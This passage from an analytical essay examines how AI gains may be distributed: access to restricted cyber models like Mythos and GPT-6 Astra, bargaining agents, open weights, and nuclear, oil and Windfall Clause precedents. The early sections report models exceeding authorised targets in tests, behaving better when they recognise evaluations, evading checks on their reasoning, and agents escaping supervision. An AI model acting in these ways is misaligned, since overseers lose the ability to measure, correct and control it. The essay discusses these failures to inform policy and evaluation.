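OpenAI's later results look much better. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and that GPT-6 Astra, which the company calls its most aligned model, never did.

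If the result holds outside the test, it is a large improvement in a few months. A score of zero doesn't rule out a small failure rate, though. A model with no failures in 100 independent trials could have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, which would mean about 36 failures among 1,200 agents. OpenAI also designed the test around an incident it had already seen, so the result is better evidence about whether that incident would recur than about new kinds of failure.

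Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 10% of real cases but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises half of all tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 5%. If it recognises 95% of them, they will measure 0.5%. The model will look ten times safer even though it behaves the same in real use.

This problem seems to be growing. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (the safety report that accompanies the models), OpenAI says that both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations and, in some tests, was better at evading checks on its written reasoning. Mowshowitz, who quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that level scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading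 and the challenges harder. His conclusion goes beyond what the scores show, but it is a reasonable warning against assuming that a new model is as safe as the last because it scores about the same.

Tests of current models provide even less evidence about later ones. Today's models have little to gain from trying to take over a bank or an army, because they would almost certainly fail. Their restraint is weak evidence of how a successor that could succeed would behave. METR also found that unreleased models drove the acceleration at Anthropic, so outsiders who test only public products may be a generation or more behind. As evidence about the dividend of 2056, a good result in 2026 mainly shows that developers can correct a fault once they have found it.

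### Whom obedient agents serve

If every agent did exactly what its owner wanted, a buyer's agent would try to lower the price and a seller's agent would try to raise it. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tests how differences in quality between the two agents affect prices and profits, using simulated consumer markets in which language models bargained for both sides. Stronger models negotiated better prices. Within the Qwen family, models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got better deals both as buyers and as sellers, whether they faced one another or DeepSeek-R1. The seller's model affected the outcome significantly more than the buyer's did.

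These were simulations, but if real markets work the same way, the advantage could favour people who are already well off. For example, if a better agent costs $300 a year and saves its owner 2% on purchases, someone who spends $40,000 a year gains $500 after paying for the agent, while someone who spends $10,000 loses $100. A large shop can spread the cost of the best available agent over thousands of customers. Competition would limit the damage, since a buyer with a weak agent can still compare shops.

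In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some AI agents in negotiations information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood it early and accurately but did not reliably get better outcomes. They often accommodated the other side without getting something they valued in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreements. Requiring agents to state what they wanted for each concession made individual moves look more strategic but did not make the final agreements more efficient. Some of the advantage may therefore currently go to whoever opens with the more extreme demand.

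The total gain from a bargain is also a poor guide to who benefits. If a buyer would pay up to $100 and a seller would accept $60, any price in between creates the same $40 of gains. At $80 they split the gains equally, but at $95 the buyer gets only $5. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people, language models and agents that calculate the best offer statistically in the same trading game. The groups could achieve similar total gains despite behaving very differently. The statistical agents bargained hard and rejected many offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models accepted most offers. Someone represented by such a model could do badly in a market that looks efficient overall.

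These experiments bear on Christiano's hope that groups could keep their share of influence if everyone had AI that served them equally well. Equal loyalty isn't enough if the agents differ in skill. Access to AI can already differ widely, even within OpenAI. In October 2026, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The $1,000 a year that Sanders expects his fund to pay would buy less than half a day of the median researcher's use.

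An obedient system could also help its owner take power illegitimately, and Forethought proposes training models to refuse. How well this protects people depends on who can remove the refusals. OpenAI supplied METR with what it called a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI ran its tests with safety filters off. Testers need to know what a model can do without its restrictions, but these cases show that refusals built into the public product may not constrain the people who hold the model. Refusals can also weaken from one version to the next. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become easier to trick into answering forbidden requests, and had to adjust when they refuse.

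A convincing test would therefore cover the versions of a model available to a company's own executives or to an army, as well as the public version. It would pair legitimate requests with illegitimate ones, such as a request for help planning to win an election and a request for help planning to ignore its result. To pass, a model would have to refuse to help with a coup while remaining useful for ordinary politics.

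### Control failures and AI income

The agents in the two July incidents gained no lasting control of money, property or public office. The incidents did affect how OpenAI spends its resources. Its researchers devoted 77% more documented working weeks to safety and alignment in September than in January, and the growth picked up after the Hugging Face attack. New limits on access to dangerous capabilities also affect who can use AI, but no known control failure has yet determined who receives the income from it.

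This doesn't count against the claim that broad sharing needs human control, because that claim is about a lasting loss of control, and these losses ended within days. The incidents don't prove the claim either. They show that agents can escape supervision, even at organisations whose job is to watch them, and that people could still stop them.

Stopping these agents did little harm because nobody depended on them. If similar agents ran the Malaysian fund's investments and share register, switching them off would also stop the dividend, and officials might hesitate for longer than an hour. Control could become harder to exercise as AI becomes reliable enough to do such work, so progress on capability failures may make control failures more harmful. For now, unreliable systems and human bottlenecks probably limit the income available to share more than escaped agents do.

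## When safety restrictions decide who benefits

Some AI capabilities are scarce because developers withhold them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to offer the model to the general public. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Defenders could use these findings to repair software, but attackers could use them to break in. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that similar capabilities would soon spread and that the people who maintain critical software needed a head start, so it had to decide who those people were.

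### Who got Mythos

Anthropic began with 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. Most of these partners were US companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026).

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), is that a successful attack on a member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

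Choosing members this way spreads some of the benefit to outsiders. When the Linux developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including a clinic in Kuala Lumpur that isn't a member. But nobody scans the clinic's own booking system, because an attack on it would affect only a few thousand people. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and the 200 or so members were at most about 0.1% of them.

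Members could also gain an advantage over their competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that selective access lets the labs earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that one analyst at Booz Allen, a US government contractor, used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems in 12 days. The firm says this would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. A competitor without the model would have to pay for the larger team.

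Between April and July, partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities. That figure comes from only 33 reports, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), so the true total is probably higher. But someone still has to fix each flaw, and Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The count also doesn't measure how many attacks a public release in April would have caused.

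Because Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, for two months the restriction also kept outsiders from using it for ordinary programming. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but passes risky requests about hacking and biology to an older model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the later Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% on a test of scientific research, while its less restricted counterpart scores 75.3%. Most users now seem to lose little outside the blocked fields.

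### The June export order

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic says it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It objected that the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

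In late June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide about a week later, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) noted that the government had not publicly explained how it was choosing the organisations.

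The two-week interruption may have done most users little harm, but it showed that a country whose hospitals rely on an American model can lose access to it in an evening. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, and the company complied that day. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Even a fair American process might give foreign users no say.

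### GPT-6 Astra's restricted features

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, which it split in August into two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for specialists in advanced security research. Blue membership removes filters that get in the way of routine defence, but it gives members almost no extra help with the most advanced work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack, 1.5% of the time with its usual safeguards and 2% of the time for Blue members. A specialised model for Red members did so 95% of the time.

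GPT-6 Astra followed in September and was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Selected Daybreak organisations got it first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers within days. OpenAI kept the most powerful hacking features for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At launch the model would review code for security but would not write exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

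The staggered launch frustrated users, and Altman apologised. Most of them had a short wait, but independent security researchers outside the trusted group had no date for the features they wanted. OpenAI's safety framework defines when a capability is dangerous enough to need stronger protection but, as The Next Web pointed out, doesn't specify who should get the capability.

### Who qualifies now

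On 6 October Anthropic merged its programmes into one with three tiers. It tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten exercises in planning and carrying out cyber operations, with five attempts at each.

| Tier | Who may apply | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone can use the public model | 0% |
| Defense Access | Security teams, small security firms, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | 8% |
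| Red Team Access | Internal and government teams that simulate attacks, and testing firms, but no individuals | 68% |
| Specialized Access | A few organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 68% |

The low score for Defense Access is intentional, because the exercises resemble attacks. According to ETV Bharat's Hindi-language report (2026), regional hospitals and municipal utilities can apply for this tier, and Anthropic aims to answer within days. *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviews each applicant for the top tier together with the US government. A Malaysian power company that wanted the fewest restrictions would therefore need to satisfy both a foreign company and a foreign government.

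Access has widened further since then. On 8 October Anthropic started offering free scans to open-source projects, and models and on-site engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. On 9 November it released Mythos 5.2, which business customers can use through a code-scanning product without joining the verification programme. Verified US public-sector defenders got access on 30 November through a cloud service for government work. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads), down from the $25 Anthropic had set for use after the April credits ran out.

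Fable 5.2, the public version, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks denied help to programmers and biologists with harmless questions.

Eligibility rules don't show which applicants get in. Most of the members Anthropic has named are large organisations. The first group included no Indian organisations, and Nasscom, India's software industry association, reportedly objected that Indian companies maintain code used all over the world. Anthropic added some Indian organisations in June but didn't name them. In November Data Ingenious, a Jaipur firm with more than 3,500 employees, announced that it had access to Mythos 5.2, according to The Tech Portal's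 *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company did not say at which tier. Acceptance rates by country and organisation size would be much better evidence than a list of successful applicants.

### Barak on control and distribution

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, discussed this conflict in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory. Fear of misuse leads people to favour control, such as keeping the best models for governments and trusted parties, while fear of concentrated power leads them to favour giving citizens, journalists and competitors strong models too. Barak thinks either extreme would probably end badly. He wants restrictions that address specific, measurable risks, and he worries most about those that limit advanced AI to a chosen few.

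In cybersecurity, Barak favours distribution at least as much as control, because he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. Companies neglect security partly because time programmers spend fixing old code is time they can't spend writing new features. If AI makes programming nearly free, that trade-off disappears. Hospitals and city halls often can't afford staff to install updates and watch for intruders, and AI agents could do this work around the clock. Barak concedes that attackers may adopt the tools sooner, so his argument is stronger for the long run than for the first few months after a new model appears.

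Barak is less sure that defenders have the advantage in biology. Someone planning a biological attack also needs materials, equipment and a way to avoid detection, but missing knowledge may be the main obstacle. Barak accepts limits on which questions models will answer as a way to "buy time", and wants governments to use that time to detect outbreaks early, prepare vaccines quickly and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He doesn't expect the limits to work forever, because freely available models are improving steadily.

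Barak also answers people who would reserve powerful models for governments and the labs themselves. He argues that those are the riskiest uses, so if a system is reliable enough for them, developers should be able to make it safe enough to share. This is a good reply to worries about a system's own reliability but a weaker one to worries about its users, because a company can vet a few hundred employees, while a public product will have some customers who want to do harm. Barak acknowledges that public access is exposed to different attacks and proposes monitoring, since a North Korean agent might not be deterred by a refusal but would fear a system that exposed the whole operation.

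### How long a head start lasts

A company can monitor only the models it runs itself. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download it, run it privately and retrain it to remove refusals. Once an open-weight model matches Mythos, Anthropic's restriction no longer keeps the capability scarce.

In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. The head start would then end between December 2026 and June 2027, 8 to 14 months after it began. Other restricted models may already be close. By November, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber 61% in Anthropic's own comparison of cyber operations, though each lab's models faced different tasks. The capability stays scarce while both companies vet their users, but a single developer can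 end that scarcity by publishing a similarly capable model.

Rivals can also catch up faster through distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic says others do this to its models on an industrial scale without permission. The company has a commercial reason to object, but a copy with the skills but not the safeguards would also shorten the head start.

The length of the head start matters most to people outside the programme. Suppose an organisation with the model repairs 10% of its remaining serious flaws each month, and one without it repairs 3%. After six months the developer releases the model to everyone. Measure the danger by adding up, month by month, the share of the original flaws that remain open while attackers also have the model. (The repair rates are invented.)

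| | Member | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10 | 10 |
| Restriction, and attackers go without the model | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| Restriction, but attackers have a similar model from the start | 10 | 13.9 |

If the restriction keeps attackers out, everyone is safer, and members gain almost three times as much as outsiders. If attackers get the model anyway, members are no safer than under an open release, and outsiders are considerably worse off because they face the same attackers with weaker tools. In this example, outsiders benefit only if attackers go without the model for a little over four of the six months. Continuing the restriction after the capability is no longer scarce therefore makes outsiders less secure without making anyone safer, and leaves members with an advantage over their competitors.

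### Zuckerberg's case for wide access

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, goes much further than Barak. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, he argues that sharing powerful AI widely is what makes it safe. He says that someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer would win cases they deserved to lose, but that courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. Similarly, he argues that a single owner of a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, while universal access would let people strengthen every system. He thinks the greatest danger comes from labs that train powerful models and keep them for themselves, since no other system could then check them.

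This last point is his strongest, and it fits Forethought's concern that a few people with exclusive access to AI could seize power. He also offers some evidence from security work, where companies dealing with incidents, including Hugging Face, have relied on open models to repair flaws. This matters because vetted models may refuse to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting refusals from the leading models.

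Zuckerberg objects to making the public wait for new models, but he supports giving the government a head start. He wants labs to provide unfinished versions, along with engineers, so that officials can protect critical systems before the public release.

Meta has a large interest in this argument. It plans to supply personal AI agents to billions of people, and the essay's proposals include fewer limits on training data, protection for distillation and no policy that delays American releases by even a month. On the day the essay appeared, Meta also announced it was publishing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta has given its independent board the power to approve its safety criteria for releases, which is at least some check on that interest. Labs that restrict access also profit from it, so neither side's motives can settle the dispute.

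Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that his essay treats safety as a matter of who holds power and doesn't address whether anyone can control the systems, even though OpenAI's agents had recently escaped supervision. If a developer can't control a model, giving it to a billion people won't help them control it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to pause advanced AI development and would pursue scientific gains with "controllable AI tools" instead.

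Zuckerberg's answer about control is that people won't hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise agents, developers will have solved alignment to individual interests. But users can judge only the behaviour they see. They would soon notice an agent that booked the wrong flights, but might never notice one that behaved well until it had a chance to gain something by behaving badly. He also admits that a self-improving system running on a fraction of the world's computers could conceivably outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes devoting most computing power to people's own goals, which requires competing labs to cooperate.

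His balance of power also depends on defence being about as easy as attack. Lawyers in court can answer each other, but a new pathogen could spread before anyone had a defence against it. Suppose one user in 100 million tries to make one with a model's help, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. Among a billion users there would be ten attempts and a 65% chance that at least one succeeded. If the developer gave access only to a million vetted users, and the same proportion of them were dangerous, the chance would be about 0.1%. Having the same model would not be enough for the other users to reduce the danger, because they would also need vaccines, masks and early warning.

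Zuckerberg wants labs to keep reducing biological risks in their models, supports limiting the production of harmful materials, and proposes adjusting the strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. Barak's approach is safer for biology because the first harmful example could be a pandemic. Their positions are much closer on cybersecurity, where the case for wide access is stronger because defenders can learn from one attack before the next.

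### Softer restrictions

Developers can take a middle course between publishing a model and withholding it by releasing it in stages, giving defenders access before the public, as OpenAI did with Astra. This works well if defenders can finish their most urgent repairs before the public release. It works less well when many flaws are waiting to be fixed, and patching is now the bottleneck. Organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, according to a joint report by three security groups quoted in CyberScoop.

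Vetting lets developers admit hospitals and turn away criminals, but applying takes staff and paperwork that the hospitals most in need of help may not have. OpenAI asks applicants for proof of identity and legal assurances, and individual members must use hardware security keys. These are reasonable precautions against a stolen account. But a clinic without a security team may gain little from being admitted, because nobody there could use the model.

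Sharing a model's results without sharing the model may suit such a clinic better. In August Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers never communicate with Mythos directly, so they can't tell it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also describes plans to build the model into security products that hospitals and utilities already use. Suppose that, in the example above, this service lets outsiders repair 8% of their flaws each month instead of 3%. Their total falls from 8.3 to 6.1 if attackers lack the model, and from 13.9 to 11 if they have it. Most of the protection goes to people who were never vetted.

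Clinics that use the service still can't decide what the model works on, and they depend on a supplier that can raise its price or withdraw. This may not matter to a clinic that only wants its booking system repaired, but it matters more to a newspaper that wants to investigate its government, or a small state that wants to check a foreign supplier's software. A list of patches isn't enough for them, because they need a capable model that follows their own instructions.

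Small states have a further problem, because the June order overrode whatever access Anthropic had promised its foreign customers. More places in the programme wouldn't protect them from another such order. A treaty that guaranteed access might, and so might a good enough open-weight model to fall back on, since nobody could switch it off from abroad. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run large security projects like Glasswing. If that body also decided who could join those projects, a government like Malaysia's could at least ask for a seat on the body.

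## What past bargains and promises to share show

A treaty that guaranteed small states access to AI would have a precedent in nuclear policy. Since the 1950s, countries with nuclear technology have offered reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised not to build bombs. Some oil-producing governments have promised their citizens a share of the revenue, and AI developers have promised to share their gains with all of humanity. Some of these commitments have lasted for decades, while others failed once keeping them became expensive.

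### Nuclear technology in return for restraint

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines how scientists and officials tried from 1944 onwards to prevent a nuclear arms race while sharing the benefits of atomic energy. The first detailed American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, called for an international authority to own uranium mines and the most dangerous plants, while countries could use safer materials for power and research. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness instead of immediate punishment, so it could work only if the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added swift penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto.

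The United States offered to give up its bombs once inspections and controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. Each side asked the other to make itself vulnerable in return for a promise, and they were still arguing when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts how the UN's atomic energy commission ended in 1952 and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) quotes Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion that a radical plan for control can win broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical".

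By then the United States had begun to share the technology without settling who would control it. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed spreading peaceful nuclear technology around the world, and the United States soon began supplying research reactors and training. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made this sharing part of an explicit exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help one another develop it. The five countries that had tested weapons before 1967 promised only to negotiate disarmament in good faith, with no deadline.

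Most treaty members have never built a bomb, but many might not have wanted one anyway. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann used data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements to test the effect of sharing. He found that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. India is the best-known example, although it had never joined the treaty. Its first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

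It is hard to tell how much of this pattern the help caused. Suppose that half of 100 countries face a serious military threat, and suppliers help 60% of the threatened countries and 20% of the others. Whether or not they get help, 20% of the threatened countries start a weapons programme, compared with 2% of the others. Then 15.5% of the countries with help start a programme, against 8% of those without, even though the help made no difference. Fuhrmann considers security threats explicitly, but nobody can measure exactly how frightened a government was. This bias is a real concern because Fuhrmann found in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* that suppliers shared nuclear technology mostly for strategic reasons, with very little support for the idea that concern about proliferation guided them.

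Other researchers dispute how far the danger extends, and four of them replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Matthew Kroenig's research links the spread of nuclear weapons specifically to help with sensitive technology, such as plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to get nuclear weapons, partly because such programmes make cheating easier to detect and sanctions more costly.

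These findings are compatible if the kind of sharing matters. A supplier that suspects cheating can stop deliveries to a country that depends on imported reactor fuel, but a country with its own enrichment plant has much less to fear from a cutoff. Using an AI model on its developer's servers is like buying fuel, while publishing the model's weights is like handing over the plant, except that copies cost almost nothing and inspectors can't count them the way they count fuel rods. For capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, the nuclear record therefore favours sharing services over sharing weights. But a supplier that can punish cheating can also cut off a customer who has kept every promise, as Anthropic's foreign users learned in June.

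### Oil money and accountable government

Norway and Alaska turned oil into lasting public wealth, while in other places oil money has helped rulers stay in power without answering to anyone. Michael Ross, a political scientist, argued in 2001 that oil tends to make states less democratic. A government that doesn't need taxes faces less pressure to represent taxpayers, and it can use the money to buy support or pay for police. (Drago and Laine's intelligence curse extends this argument to AI.)

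Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this "resource curse" in 2011. They followed individual countries over many decades instead of comparing oil-rich countries with oil-poor ones, and found that rising resource income did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Poor government may instead cause dependence on oil, by keeping a country from developing other industries. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm to democracy appeared mainly after the 1970s, when governments took over income that foreign oil companies had kept. If they are right, the harm depends largely on whether the money goes directly to the state. That would be another reason to give citizens shares in their own names instead of relying on a state fund.

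Resource-rich countries with good institutions seem to have done better economically. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found in 2006 that resources slowed growth where institutions rewarded people for seizing wealth, but not where they rewarded people for producing it. Norway already had a long-established parliament, independent courts and a capable civil service when oil companies made their first big discovery there in 1969, and it could wait until 1990 to create a fund for saving the money. Botswana had much less time to prepare, since it found diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, yet it kept holding competitive elections. Good institutions improve the odds of a good result but don't guarantee it. Venezuela had four decades of elected government while it lived off oil, and still lost its democracy.

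Alaska set up its oil fund just before most of the money arrived. The state had quickly spent much of the $900 million it earned from selling oil leases in 1969. In 1976, a year before its pipeline opened, voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. However, the constitution protects only the fund's savings, not the dividend. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend roughly in half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court ruled a year later that it has to compete with other spending in the ordinary budget. A Malaysian law could protect the capital of an AI fund in the same way and still let politicians in 2056 decide that year's dividend.

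Norway and Alaska don't show what happens once citizens' work has lost its value, because their governments still needed them to run schools, ports and police while the oil money came in.

### The terms of the Windfall Clause

A country that can't tax an AI company might receive a share of its profits only if the company has agreed to give one. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues propose that companies commit to sharing extreme profits in a binding contract, signed while such profits still look unlikely. They define a windfall as annual pre-tax profits of roughly 1% or more of the world's annual economic output. Their illustrative brackets work like those of an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket. A company with profits of 2% of world output would owe the following.

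| Bracket (profits as a share of world output) | Profits in the bracket | Rate | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9% | 1% | 0.009% |
| 1% to 10% | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Total | 2% | | 0.209% |

The company would give away about 10% of its profits. The rate rises to 50% on profits above 10% of world output, so a company with profits equal to 20% of world output would give away about 34% of them.

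O'Keefe and colleagues use a projection of $268 trillion for world output in 2060, in 2010 dollars. A donation of 0.209% of that output would be about $560 billion a year, or $56 each for ten billion people. That would matter a great deal to the poorest if they received most of it, but it wouldn't replace anyone's wages. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal also leaves control of the technology in private hands.

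Companies might sign because the promise costs little when the windfall is distant. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it earned that much, it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting at 10% a year and allowing for the low odds, they put the present cost of signing at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the most generous American company donated in 2015. By the same method, the promise would cost about $1.4 trillion once the chance had risen to 50% and the profits were five years away.

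Waiting also makes the contract harder to defend in court if shareholders object that directors are giving away their money. O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would judge the gift by its expected cost on the day of signing, so directors who signed early could more easily show that benefits such as public goodwill and easier recruitment were worth it. The 1% bracket also helps legally, because a company that has already made small payments can't easily claim later that it never meant to be bound. Few companies would have made such payments so far. Apple's profits in 2018, for example, were about 0.06% of world output, too small to owe anything.

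The contract can close some loopholes. It can cover subsidiaries, so that moving profits between them achieves nothing, and it can count the price of any AI assets the company sells. But a company might still hold its profits down with unnecessary spending. O'Keefe and colleagues also recognise a worse problem: a company that owed such sums would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and might threaten judges or bribe lawmakers. They suggest giving the body that distributes the money a stake in the company, and access to any AI that would help the company in court. (That stake would carry no votes, so it would provide little control.)

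Even a contract that works could concentrate power. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit companies' managers and give them more power than ordinary corporate governance does, which could undo some of the clause's calming effect on a race. This is a good reason to keep managers out of decisions about who gets the money, although O'Keefe and colleagues consider allowing them some influence to win their support.

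One of their precedents is the Belgian company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which made enormous profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money for social welfare in the Congo. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits, and the Congolese, who were supposed to benefit, had no way to insist on the payment.

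### OpenAI's profit cap

O'Keefe and colleagues also cite a promise OpenAI had recently made. In March 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, set up a company to raise money and limited what its investors and employees could earn. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. TechCrunch pointed out that someone who invested $10 million would have to earn $1 billion before the cap had any effect. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) described its commitment to its mission as legal as well as personal. It expected lower caps in later rounds, but added that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

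According to 2023 press reports collected in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, one such update would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the update. A cap of 100 times the original investment would pass 600 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty, and an investment that grew by less than 20% a year would never reach it.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a more thorough change. Its business would become a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. A separate nonprofit would fund work in health, education and science but no longer control the company. Investors strongly influenced what followed. SoftBank made $22.5 billion of investment conditional on OpenAI completing a restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). The October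 2025 restructuring left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control but removed the profit caps, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the change, compares the nonprofit's stake before and after. The nonprofit had held about 2% of the company, according to 2023 reporting, plus the right to all profits above the caps. It gave up that right and received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for an undisclosed number of extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

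Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps of all investors and employees add up to $5 trillion. (The figure is invented, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the caps.)

| Value the company eventually pays out | Nonprofit's part under the old terms | Nonprofit's part under the new terms, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0.02 trillion | $0.26 trillion |
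| $5 trillion | $0.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $15.1 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

In this example, the foundation does better under the new terms unless the company pays out more than about $6.6 trillion. OpenAI designed the cap for success on that scale. To match the old terms on a $20 trillion payout, the warrant would have to raise the foundation's stake from 26% to about 76%. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, doubts that OpenAI will honour the warrant, because it took away the nonprofit's previous rights.

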